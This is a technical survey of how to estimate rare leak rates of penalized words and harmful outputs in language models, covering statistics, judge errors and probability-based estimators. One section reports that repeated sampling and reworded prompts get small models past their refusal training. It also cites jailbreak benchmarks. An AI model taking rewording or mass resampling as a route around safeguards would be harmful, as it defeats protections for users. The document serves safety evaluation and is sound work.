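Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer that often includes words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Several teams have penalized these words to make the reasoning shorter or more persistent. The words are common enough that a modest number of responses gives a usable count.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct count in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They subtracted 3 from the logits of words that signal a change of approach, and sampled 32 responses per problem at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The table gives the average number of these words per response on two mathematics tests, MATH500-Hard and AIME 2024, and on the science test GPQA Diamond.

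| Model | Test | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500-Hard | 12.6 | 5.7 | 2.2-fold |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 21.1 | 7.3 | 2.9-fold |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 1.2-fold |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 1.8-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 2.4-fold |

A penalty of 3 should make a rare token about 20 times less likely, or about 70 times if the software subtracts it before dividing by the temperature. The measured reductions are much smaller, probably in large part because the penalty lapses 600 tokens into each line of thought. With the penalty, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 942 tokens between switching words, so many of the remaining words must have come after the penalty had lapsed. The lapse can't explain the whole difference, though. On GPQA, QwQ averaged only 433 tokens between switching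 words, so a good share of them appeared while the penalty was active.

In the same data, the size of the drop depends on whether leaks are counted per response or per token. On MATH500-Hard, the number of switching words per response fell by more than half, but the average interval between them grew by only 16%, from 446 to 518 tokens. If the penalty also made responses shorter, the count per response would fall more than the rate per token.

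Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, which lowered the count only from 13.8 to 12.0. The prompt did not forbid the words, so this is not quite a comparison between a penalty and an instruction to avoid them.

A much larger set of experiments, reported in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), measured how a penalty affects the length and accuracy of reasoning. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues penalized 50 hesitation tokens by 0.5 to 4 throughout generation, mainly in quantized models, whose weights are stored at low precision to save memory. In a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, every penalty in that range shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect, so the result depends on which tokens are penalized.

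However, output length is a poor substitute for a count of leaks. At the temperature of 0.6 used in these experiments, the smallest penalty should cut a rare token's probability by a factor of about 2.3 and the largest by a factor of nearly 800, if the software subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature. Over the same range of penalties, length fell by only 12% to 23%. Either the hesitation words declined much less than the formula implies for rare tokens, or the models kept reasoning at length without them.

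Lotfi and colleagues also counted how often a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, the behavior that the words are supposed to signal. GPT-5 classified the errors, using instructions that the team had tuned until its classifications agreed with human judgments over 95% of the time. In the most heavily affected version of the small model, the best of the eight penalties they tried reduced these errors from 139 to 58 on 500 mathematics problems, so 42% remained.

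In a control from the same study, penalizing 50 digits, symbols and formatting tokens instead lengthened reasoning by up to 41% and reduced accuracy by up to 9.5%. The model often has no substitute for these tokens. Hesitation words appeared among the 20 most likely candidates two to four times as often at uncertain steps as at more certain ones. Results for "wait" may therefore overstate how well the same penalty would work on a name in contexts where the model is confident.

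Researchers have also reduced hesitation words, without eliminating them, by changing the model's internal computation instead of its logits. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that removing internal features that promote these words cut "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Removing a second group of related features lowered the rate to 0.5.

### Red tokens in watermarked text

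Watermarking provides the cleanest measurement of a standing penalty, because a detector can count the penalized tokens exactly. In an experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with a penalty of 2 on a random half of the vocabulary, about 20% of tokens still came from that half. The overall log-odds of a penalized token were therefore about −1.4, compared with −2 if the probability before the penalty had been evenly split between the two halves at every step.

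The penalty had the least effect in the outputs with too few green tokens for detection. These typically contained passages that the model had memorized from human-written text and was reproducing almost word for word. For the same reason, a mild penalty on a few words of a known text is unlikely to stop a model from reciting it.

Some later watermarks deliberately skip low-entropy passages. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a variant that applies no bias when the entropy at a step is below a threshold. This rule suits a watermark, but in a ban list it would permit the leaks that are hardest to prevent.

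### Other forms of a banned word

A penalty can suppress all the tokens it targets and still let the forbidden string or meaning through. *Negative lexical constraints in neural machine translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of keeping chosen words out of translations. According to Paech and colleagues' summary, models could still produce a banned word with a slightly different spelling or in a closely related form, and Jon's team tested simple remedies.

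*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes an early example of asking GPT-3 for the capital of France while penalizing the token " Paris". Keeping the name out also required a penalty on " par", the beginning of a lowercase variant. With both penalties, greedy decoding gave "France is a country". Because this is a single prompt, it shows only that a penalized word can still appear through different tokens.

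Newer experiments are designed to close such routes in advance. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of 17 hesitation words. They removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh", and set the logits of the remaining matches to a large negative value. *DoubtLess* (2026) applied a bias of −100 to the same 17 words and needed 89 token IDs to cover the single-token forms, or about five per word. Neither list can prevent a model from building a listed word from smaller tokens.

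The odds formula shows roughly how much that gap could matter. Suppose the standard token for a name has a probability of 0.9999, and the first piece of an unusual split has a probability of one in a million. A hard ban divides the probability of every allowed token by the remaining 0.0001, so the unusual piece rises to 1%. A penalty of 20 raises it almost as much and leaves the standard token with a probability of about 2 in 100,000. If the model usually went on to complete the name, the respelling would be by far the larger risk, and no increase in the penalty would reduce it. These probabilities are invented, and no published experiment seems to give the rate at which current models respell a penalized word. The spelling errors under the long token bans in the Antislop study may come from the same process, but Paech and colleagues did not trace their cause.

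Their backtracking sampler searches the text instead of the tokens, so it finds a banned word regardless of how it is split into tokens or capitalized. But it matches whole words, so an entry for "tapestry" does not cover "tapestries". Banning one set of clichés can also bring out others. According to comments in the team's configuration file, extra rounds of analysis "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". The reported 100% suppression therefore applies only to the patterns on the list.

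Meanings are even harder to suppress. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that models kept checking their own work under the near-hard ban on hesitation words. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still pointed out an invalid root and discarded it, without using "wait" or "hmm". The ban did shorten reasoning in every model series they tested.

Instructions can leave a similar trace. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept's name appeared in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt mentioned the concept, in 10.0% when it did not, and in none when the prompt said to avoid it. However, when the instruction to avoid the concept described it without naming it, the text was slightly closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that left it out altogether. The difference was 0.012 on a similarity scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.022.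 A reader might not notice it, and a count of forbidden words would have missed it. The experiment tested instructions, not logit penalties.

### Rare leaks in small experiments

All these experiments are small compared with the traffic of a large service. The Antislop study has 1,000 outputs per condition, the watermark test has about 500, and the AIME 2024 results come from 30 problems with 32 responses each. If one output in a million leaked, a set of 1,000 would have a 99.9% chance of containing no leak.

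Pooling makes the problem worse for anyone interested in a particular word. A suppression rate for 8,000 patterns depends mostly on the frequent ones, so a rare name that survives every time it comes up would hardly affect the total. Average counts per response are also limited, because the per-sequence leak rate requires the number of responses without the word, which can't be calculated from an average.

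In the two-context example, finding no leaks in an experiment would establish little about the leak rate. A thousand generations of 500 tokens would include only about five of the confident steps that cause nearly all the leaks. With a penalty of 10, the expected number of leaks is 1.6, and there is about a 20% chance of seeing none. The expected number falls to 0.015 with a penalty of 15 and 0.0001 with a penalty of 20. The experiment would almost certainly find no leaks at either of these two penalties, even though leaks are about 150 times as frequent at 15 as at 20.

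## Counting leaks in sampled generations

The simplest way to estimate a leak rate is to generate ordinary outputs with the penalty in place and count how many contain the forbidden output. This method, called direct sampling, needs no access to the model's probabilities and no theory about confident contexts, and researchers usually check other methods against it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) call it the current state of the art for estimating how often a model produces a rare kind of text, but they note that the estimate will almost certainly be zero if the event is rare enough.

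### How many generations a count needs

Suppose a developer draws *n* independent generations and finds *k* that contain a leak. The estimate of the per-sequence leak rate *q* is *k*/*n*. The count *k* follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the estimate is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). Dividing by *q* gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − *q*) / (*nq*)) ≈ 1/√(*nq*).

The relative precision of the estimate depends only on the number of leaking generations observed, which is *nq* on average. Four leaking generations give a relative standard error of about 50%, and a hundred give 10%. Reaching 10% therefore takes about 100/*q* generations, which is 10⁸ for a leak rate of one in a million and 10¹¹ for one in a billion. At 500 tokens per generation and 10,000 tokens a second, generating the first sample would take about two months and the second about 160 years.

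In the two-context example, the cost climbs steeply with the penalty:

| Penalty *b* | Generations with a leak | Generations for a 95% chance of seeing any leak | Generations for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 640 | 1,900 | 64,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 66,000 | 200,000 | 6.6 million |
| 20 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

A developer may only want to know whether a larger penalty has halved the leak rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per system, with 80% power at a one-sided 5% significance level. When the initial leak rate *q* is small, detecting a halving takes about 37/*q* generations at each penalty, or 37 million if *q* is one in a million.

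When the count is small, the usual interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate is unreliable. For three leaks in a million generations, it would run from below zero to 6.4 per million. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, never goes below zero, and here it runs from 0.6 to 8.8 per million. Its lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing three or more leaks is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of seeing three or fewer is 2.5%. For their direct counts, Dorman and colleagues use the Wilson interval, an approximation that also never goes below zero.

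### When no leak appears

A test that finds no leak still gives an upper limit on the leak rate *q*. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* generations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *q* ≈ ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the zero-count case of the one-sided exact interval. Kaur calculates that no harmful output in 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%. The 95% level is a choice. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many documents match a description, uses 90% instead, and the limit is then about 2.3/*n*. At the 95% level, a developer needs three million generations without a leak to conclude that the rate is below one in a million.

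The limit is only an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. A clean result is also weak evidence that a change has helped. Kaur compares a harm rate of one in 1,000 with half that rate. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which rate is true. A clean run would need about 4,600 prompts to be only a tenth as likely under the higher rate, or about 460,000 if the higher rate were one in 100,000 and the lower one still half that.

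If no word on a long ban list appeared in *n* generations, the limit of 3/*n* applies to the whole list and so to every word on it. If some words leaked and the developer wants limits for all the others at once, the limits have to be looser, because the test could easily have missed one of many rare words by chance. For a list of 2,000 words, a cautious limit for each word is ln(2,000/0.05)/*n*, or about 10.6/*n*.

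All of this requires the number of generations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' published evaluations, points out that a reported rate of 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the report gives the denominator or the rounding rule. For example, four leaks in 1,000 generations is a rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

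### From one generation to many

If each generation leaks with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one leak in *N* generations is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If each generation leaks independently with probability *q*, the probability of at least one leak in *N* generations is close to *Nq* while *Nq* is small, then levels off toward 1. If *q* is one in a million, the probability is 1% for 10,000 generations, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. The expected number of leaking generations in a million is one, but 37% of batches of that size contain none.

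A clean test does not rule out leaks in later use. By the rule of three, *q* could still be as high as 3/*n* after *n* generations without a leak. At that rate, the formula gives the next *n* generations a 95% chance of containing a leak. Even three million clean generations would be compatible with the 2,500 leaking responses a day in the earlier example of a large service.

### Repeated prompts and fresh prompts

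The formula holds if every generation uses the same prompt, with *q* as that prompt's leak rate, or if each uses a new prompt drawn at random, with *q* as the average leak rate over prompts. Developers often run a fixed set of prompts several times each instead, and the total number of generations then overstates the effective sample size.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 leaks 10% of the time, perhaps because it asks for the forbidden word, and that the others never leak. The average leak rate is one in 10,000. With a budget of 10,000 generations, the expected number of leaking generations is one however the developer spends it, but the chance of seeing any leak varies widely:

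| Design | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, one generation each | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 100 generations each | 9.5% |
| One prompt, 10,000 generations | 0.1% |

Repeated sampling is still the right way to measure a particular prompt's leak rate. If one of the 100 prompts leaks, its 100 generations will almost certainly reveal the leak and give a rough estimate of its rate, but they provide almost no information about the other prompts.

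Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur applies this to benchmarks that contain many variants of the same prompt, where clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. The correlation in the example above is also about 0.1, so with 100 generations per prompt, the design effect is 10.9. The 10,000 generations are therefore about as informative as 920 generations that each come from a different prompt.

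Published results don't always allow this adjustment. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. These figures give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful responses is unknown, because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

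An average over prompts can also hide high leak rates on individual prompts. In the example, the average is one in 10,000. A user with an ordinary prompt never sees the forbidden word, but a user with a leaking prompt sees it about once in ten attempts, so pressing "regenerate" a few times could be enough to produce it. A report should therefore give the highest rates found for individual prompts as well as the average.

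The average also depends on the choice of prompts. A count from one set of prompts puts no limit on the leak rate for another without an assumption connecting them. Kaur used a measure of text similarity to compare two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. For a penalized name, the equivalent mistake would be to test only with general questions when some users will ask about the person.

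### Clusters within a generation

Leaks can also cluster within a generation, so the expected number of leaks can be well above the number of generations that contain one. A prompt that makes a word likely at one point will often make it likely at others, and language models tend to repeat what is already in their context.

Training text seems to be one source of this tendency. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) examined 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model that learns to predict such text will learn the same pattern. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the probability of a repeated token almost always rose with each further repetition. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that in such a loop the probabilities soon level off near 1. *Why Full-Duplex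 Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in two speech models. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

None of these experiments used a logit penalty, but the odds formula suggests what would happen under one. If a first leak raised the forbidden mass at a later step from 0.5 to 0.99, a penalty of 10 would leave a residual probability of one in 220 at that step instead of one in 22,000. Further leaks would therefore be much more likely once the first had occurred.

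Leaks in the same generation are not independent, so counting each one as a separate event understates the error. If 100 leaks all come from four generations, treating them as separate gives a relative standard error of 10%, but the true figure is at least 50% because only four generations leaked. Counting the generations that contain a leak avoids this problem, and the number of leaks in each can be reported separately.

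### Repeated sampling of harmful requests

The largest published count of this kind concerns harmful responses, not penalized words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as a request for help with a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. They did not try to get around the models' safeguards. For each model and request, they generated one greedy output and 10,000 outputs at temperature 1. A model trained as a judge scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted outputs scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

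The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful output:

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The experiment shows how different a system can look after one output and after 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more once the number of samples per request passed 1,000. The models refused because of their safety training, and none ran under a logit penalty, so the percentages don't show how often a penalized word leaks.

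The right-hand column gives, very roughly, the share of requests with harmful-response rates above one in 10,000, not the rate of harmful responses itself. A request with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 outputs, and a request with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance. Requests that produced no harmful response are not necessarily safe, since by the rule of three each could still have a rate of up to three in 10,000. Some of the difference between the columns may also come from the switch from greedy decoding to sampling rather than from the number of attempts.

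Angell and colleagues also tested how much a request's wording matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and estimated the harmful-response rates by reweighting instead of counting directly. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Ten thousand repetitions of the original would probably have produced no harmful responses. If leak rates under a penalty are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, a developer should use much of the available sampling on variants of each prompt.

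### Errors in the detector

The calculations so far assume that the count is right, which is nearly true for forbidden strings. A text search has almost no false positives if it matches whole words, so that "pot" does not match "potato". But it can miss variants, such as plurals, words broken up by hyphens and words with look-alike letters from another alphabet. If the search finds a share *s* of all leaks, known as its sensitivity, the estimated rate is about *s* × *q* instead of *q*. A search that finds half the leaks halves the estimated rate, and the upper limit after a test that finds no leaks rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. An error of this size is often tolerable for rates that can range over several orders of magnitude.

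A model used to detect forbidden meanings can miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in the conversations of AI agents that handle transactions. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the upper limit on the leak rate after a test that finds no leaks would be 15/*n*. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, such a test gives no usable limit.

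False positives do more damage when the event is rare. If *f* is the share of clean generations that the judge wrongly flags, the total share flagged is

*s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, its uncorrected estimate of a one-in-a-million leak rate will be about a thousand times too high. Among ten million generations, about ten contain a leak. The judge flags about nine of those, along with about 10,000 clean generations. The estimate would be almost the same if the true leak rate were zero.

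Pinterest faces the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of views are violations and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of all flags are wrong. The team therefore tunes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, gives the general condition. For half of all flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as any other case. At a base rate of one in a million, it must be about a million times as likely.

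Current judges fall far short of that on difficult material. The judges behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, although the prompts were designed to get around safeguards and made the responses unusually hard to classify. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) had a model answer 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one "success" depended heavily on the detector. It was 100% for a search only for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% for a trained classifier and 50% for a large model with detailed criteria. An informal check by hand put it at about 42%.

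The same doubt applies to the count by Angell and colleagues, who acknowledge that their judge is fallible. One false flag among 10,000 outputs is enough to count a request as harmful, so a uniform false-positive rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B even if no output were harmful. The results for Olmo-3-7B are somewhat reassuring. The judge flagged none of the 10,000 outputs for 82% of that model's requests, which implies a false-positive rate of at most about two in 100,000 if the rate was the same for every request. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's.

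*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more reason for caution. People labeled 6,642 outputs that the same judge had flagged at an equivalent cutoff, and by the paper's counts only 1,437 were harmful. The percentages printed beside those counts are swapped, so the exact share is uncertain. Many of the outputs also came from prompts altered to defeat safeguards, which the repeated-sampling experiment did not use.

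If *s* and *f* are known, a standard correction recovers the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it simply solves the equation above for *q*:

*q* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001 flags 280 of 100,000 generations, or 0.28%. The corrected rate is (0.0028 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.2%. At that rate, 200 true leaks would give 180 correct flags and the 99,800 clean generations would give about 100 false ones, for a total of about 280.

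Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate *s* and *f* from a calibration set that people have also labeled, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. Its classifier was wrong on 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2% with an exact 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. That error rate may be low enough for estimating how often a common event occurs.

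When leaks are rare, most of the error in the estimated leak rate comes from uncertainty in *f*, the judge's false-positive rate. Generating more text for the judge to score does not reduce that uncertainty, because *f* is estimated from a calibration set of generations that people have labeled clean. If the true *f* is one in 1,000, a calibration set of 1,000 clean generations gives a standard error of about 0.001, which is 1,000 times a leak rate of one in a million. To measure that leak rate to within 10%, people would have to label about 100 billion clean generations.

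The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the calibration set as on the text under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration set across models depends on this assumption, and that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together. A logit penalty could well break the assumption, because it can push a model toward odd spellings and roundabout wording that don't appear in the normal text used for calibration. Dobi and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having people label a random part of the sample the judge scores.

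A more practical approach for rare leaks is to have people read everything the judge flags. In the example with ten million generations, they would read about 10,000 texts, including the nine real leaks that the judge caught. These readers must be very accurate too. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, they would report about 100 leaks that did not exist. Readers can realistically be accurate enough for a forbidden name, but probably not for a forbidden meaning, where careful readers often disagree. In that case, a rate of one in a million may be impossible to measure by counting, however many generations the developer samples.

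## Calculating leak rates from the model's own probabilities

A direct count records only whether each generation contains a leak. But the software computes the residual probability of the forbidden tokens before every draw, including the many draws that produce no leak. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the leak rate even if no leak appears. For a rare token, a few thousand generations can then give as good an estimate as a direct count over billions. A penalty removes much of this advantage, because most of the remaining leaks come from contexts that a small sample is likely to miss.

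### Adding up probabilities until the first leak

Let *r*ₜ be the residual probability at step *t* of a generation under the penalty. For each generation, *r*ₜ is summed from the first step through the step of the first leak, or through the end of the text if there is no leak. The average of these sums over many generations is an unbiased estimate of the per-sequence leak rate *q*.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *N*ₜ be 1 if the generation reaches step *t* without a leak, and 0 otherwise. Given the context at step *t*, the first leak occurs there with probability *N*ₜ*r*ₜ. Averaging over contexts, the probability that the first leak occurs at step *t* is E[*N*ₜ*r*ₜ]. A generation has at most one first leak, so these probabilities add up to the probability of any leak:

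*q* = E[Σₜ *N*ₜ*r*ₜ].

Suppose that a generation has three steps, with residual probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 as long as no leak has occurred. There are three cases:

| Outcome | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leak at step 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| First leak at step 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| No leak before step 3 | 0.45 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8 |

The average sum is 0.01 + 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.64. Calculating *q* directly gives the same result, because the chance of no leak is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. In the last case the sum is 0.8 whether or not step 3 leaks, because the software computes the probability before it draws the token.

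Continuing the sum past any leaks to the end of every generation gives the expected number of leaks instead. Dividing that total by the number of steps gives the per-step leak rate.

The sum usually, but not always, varies less between generations than a count of zeros and ones. If *r* is 0.5 at each of 20 steps, nearly every generation leaks, so the count is almost always 1, while the sum may be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or more. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, applied the same idea to a measure of how far two models differ, and stated a theorem that the method never increases the variance. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, disprove the theorem with a counterexample of two short strings, and in their tests of the same measure, plain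 sampling had the lower variance for 1.5% of 4,096 prompts.

### Reference values for very rare tokens

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used the first-leak sum in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They needed trustworthy probabilities for very rare events to test another method, and chose the event that a given token appears at least once in a short generation. Neither of their models had a penalty, so the sum used the forbidden mass instead of the residual probability.

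For each model and length they generated 1,024,000 outputs. One set of outputs serves every token in the vocabulary, because the software computes all the next-token probabilities anyway. The rarest tokens they report are:

| Model | Length | Token | Probability of appearing | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50 tokens | "ThumbnailImage" | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% |
| Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters | 10 tokens | "meio" | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32% |

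A direct count of a million outputs would almost certainly have found neither token. Matching these standard errors by counting would take about five trillion outputs for each token. The reported figures imply that for a 10% error, summing probabilities would take about 5,600 outputs for the GPT-2 token and 18,000 for the Gemma token, while counting would take about 25 billion and 93 billion.

The method improves less on counting when an event needs several tokens. Yang and colleagues also estimated how often "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order, not necessarily side by side, in ten tokens from GPT-2. From 512,000 outputs, they estimated a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 7.2%. Only outputs that already contain "the" and then "was" contribute to this sum, so the model still has to produce the first two words by chance. Counting occurrences in the same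 number of outputs would have given a relative standard error of about 125%.

These standard errors come from the sampled outputs, so they don't account for contexts that the sample missed. If one generation in 250 million reached a context where "ThumbnailImage" was nearly certain, the true probability would be about double the estimate, but a million outputs would probably contain no such context. Such contexts may be unlikely for an obscure token in short texts from a fixed prompt, but they are the main source of leaks for a penalized word.

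### Precision under a penalty

Suppose the steps are independent, and write *r̄* for the average residual probability, which is the per-step leak rate. When leaks are rare, a relative standard error of 10% requires about

- 100 / *r̄* steps by counting leaks, and
- 100 × (E[*r*²] / *r̄*² − 1) steps by averaging the probabilities.

Averaging the probabilities needs fewer steps than counting leaks, by a factor of about *r̄* / E[*r*²], which is one divided by the average residual probability at the steps where leaks occur. If a typical leak occurs at a step where its probability was one in 1,000, averaging needs 1,000 times fewer steps, but if the probability was one half, it needs only half as many.

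In the two-context example, nearly all leaks come from the one step in 100,000 where the model is confident, so the gain is 1/*r* for those steps:

| Penalty *b* | *r* at confident steps | Steps needed by counting | Steps needed by averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 3.2 |
| 15 | 0.0030 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 330 |
| 20 | 0.000021 | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 49,000 |

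Averaging removes the randomness of the draw at each confident step, but the number of confident steps in the sample is still random. A precision of 10% takes about 100 confident steps, and finding that many takes 10 million steps, whatever the penalty. If the same leak rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ were spread evenly across steps, every step would have exactly that residual probability, so a single step would give the rate with no sampling error.

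A penalty makes a word's leak probability less even across steps, because it suppresses leaks far more at ordinary steps than at confident ones. Suppose confident steps were one in 100 million, a thousand times rarer than in the example. Without a penalty, ordinary steps would hold 99% of the forbidden mass, and averaging would need about a million steps, 100 times fewer than counting. With a penalty of 10, confident steps would produce nearly 99% of the leaks, and averaging would need about 10 billion steps, about a third as many as counting.

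More generally, if the share of steps with log-odds above *x* falls as exp(−*λx*), as in the exponential tail described earlier, and *λ* is below 1, the average residual probability at leaks is about 1 − *λ*, whatever the penalty. The gain is therefore 1/(1 − *λ*), or 1.1 at *λ* = 0.1 and 2 at *λ* = 0.5. The rough estimates of *λ* for models with more than a billion parameters were all below 0.5, so the gain would be less than twofold for words that the context can force. For a word with good substitutes, *λ* may exceed 1, and the gain then grows quickly with *b*.

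A sample that is too small can also be badly misleading. In the two-context example, 200 generations of 500 tokens have a 37% chance of containing no confident step. The calculation would then give a leak rate of 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ with a standard error of zero, when the true rate at *b* = 10 is about 69,000 times higher. A direct count of zero is at least obviously weak evidence. Without some assumption about unseen contexts, a calculated rate does not lower the upper limit from the rule of three. After *n* independent steps, a leak could still be nearly certain at up to 3/*n* of all steps.

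### One set of generations for every penalty

A developer who stores the log-odds of the forbidden mass at each step can subtract any penalty *b* and convert the result to the residual probability under that penalty. A single set of generations is therefore enough to approximate the leak rate for every penalty.

The approximation fails when the penalty changes which contexts the model reaches. Suppose a user asks for a name, and the forbidden mass at that point is 0.9999. Without a penalty, the model writes the name immediately. With *b* = 10, it writes something else 69% of the time, and the name may then be just as likely at the next opportunity. If there are four such opportunities, the chance of at least one leak is about 78%. The text recorded without the penalty contains only the first opportunity, so a calculation from it gives 31%. If the penalized model changes the subject instead,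 the calculation overestimates the leak rate.

For the per-sequence rate, generating the text under a hard ban removes this error. A penalty of any size leaves the allowed tokens in the same proportions to one another. Until the first leak, the penalized model therefore chooses among them exactly as it would under a hard ban, and *b* affects only the chance of a leak at each step. The probability of a leak-free text under the penalty equals its probability under the ban times (1 − *r*ₜ) for every step. Summing over all leak-free texts gives

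*q*(*b*) = 1 − E[Πₜ (1 − *r*ₜ(*b*))],

where the average is over texts generated under the ban, and *r*ₜ(*b*) follows from the stored log-odds. In the three-step example, every such text gives the exact answer, 0.64. In general, the variance is never higher than that of the first-leak sum or of a direct count, because the formula averages over all the points at which a given text could have leaked.

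In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) use the same construction to estimate when an event will first occur. They exclude the event's tokens at every step before the one in question. To weight each sample, they take the total probability of the tokens still allowed at each step and multiply these totals over all steps. They did not use penalties, so the extension to every *b* comes from the odds formula, not their experiments.

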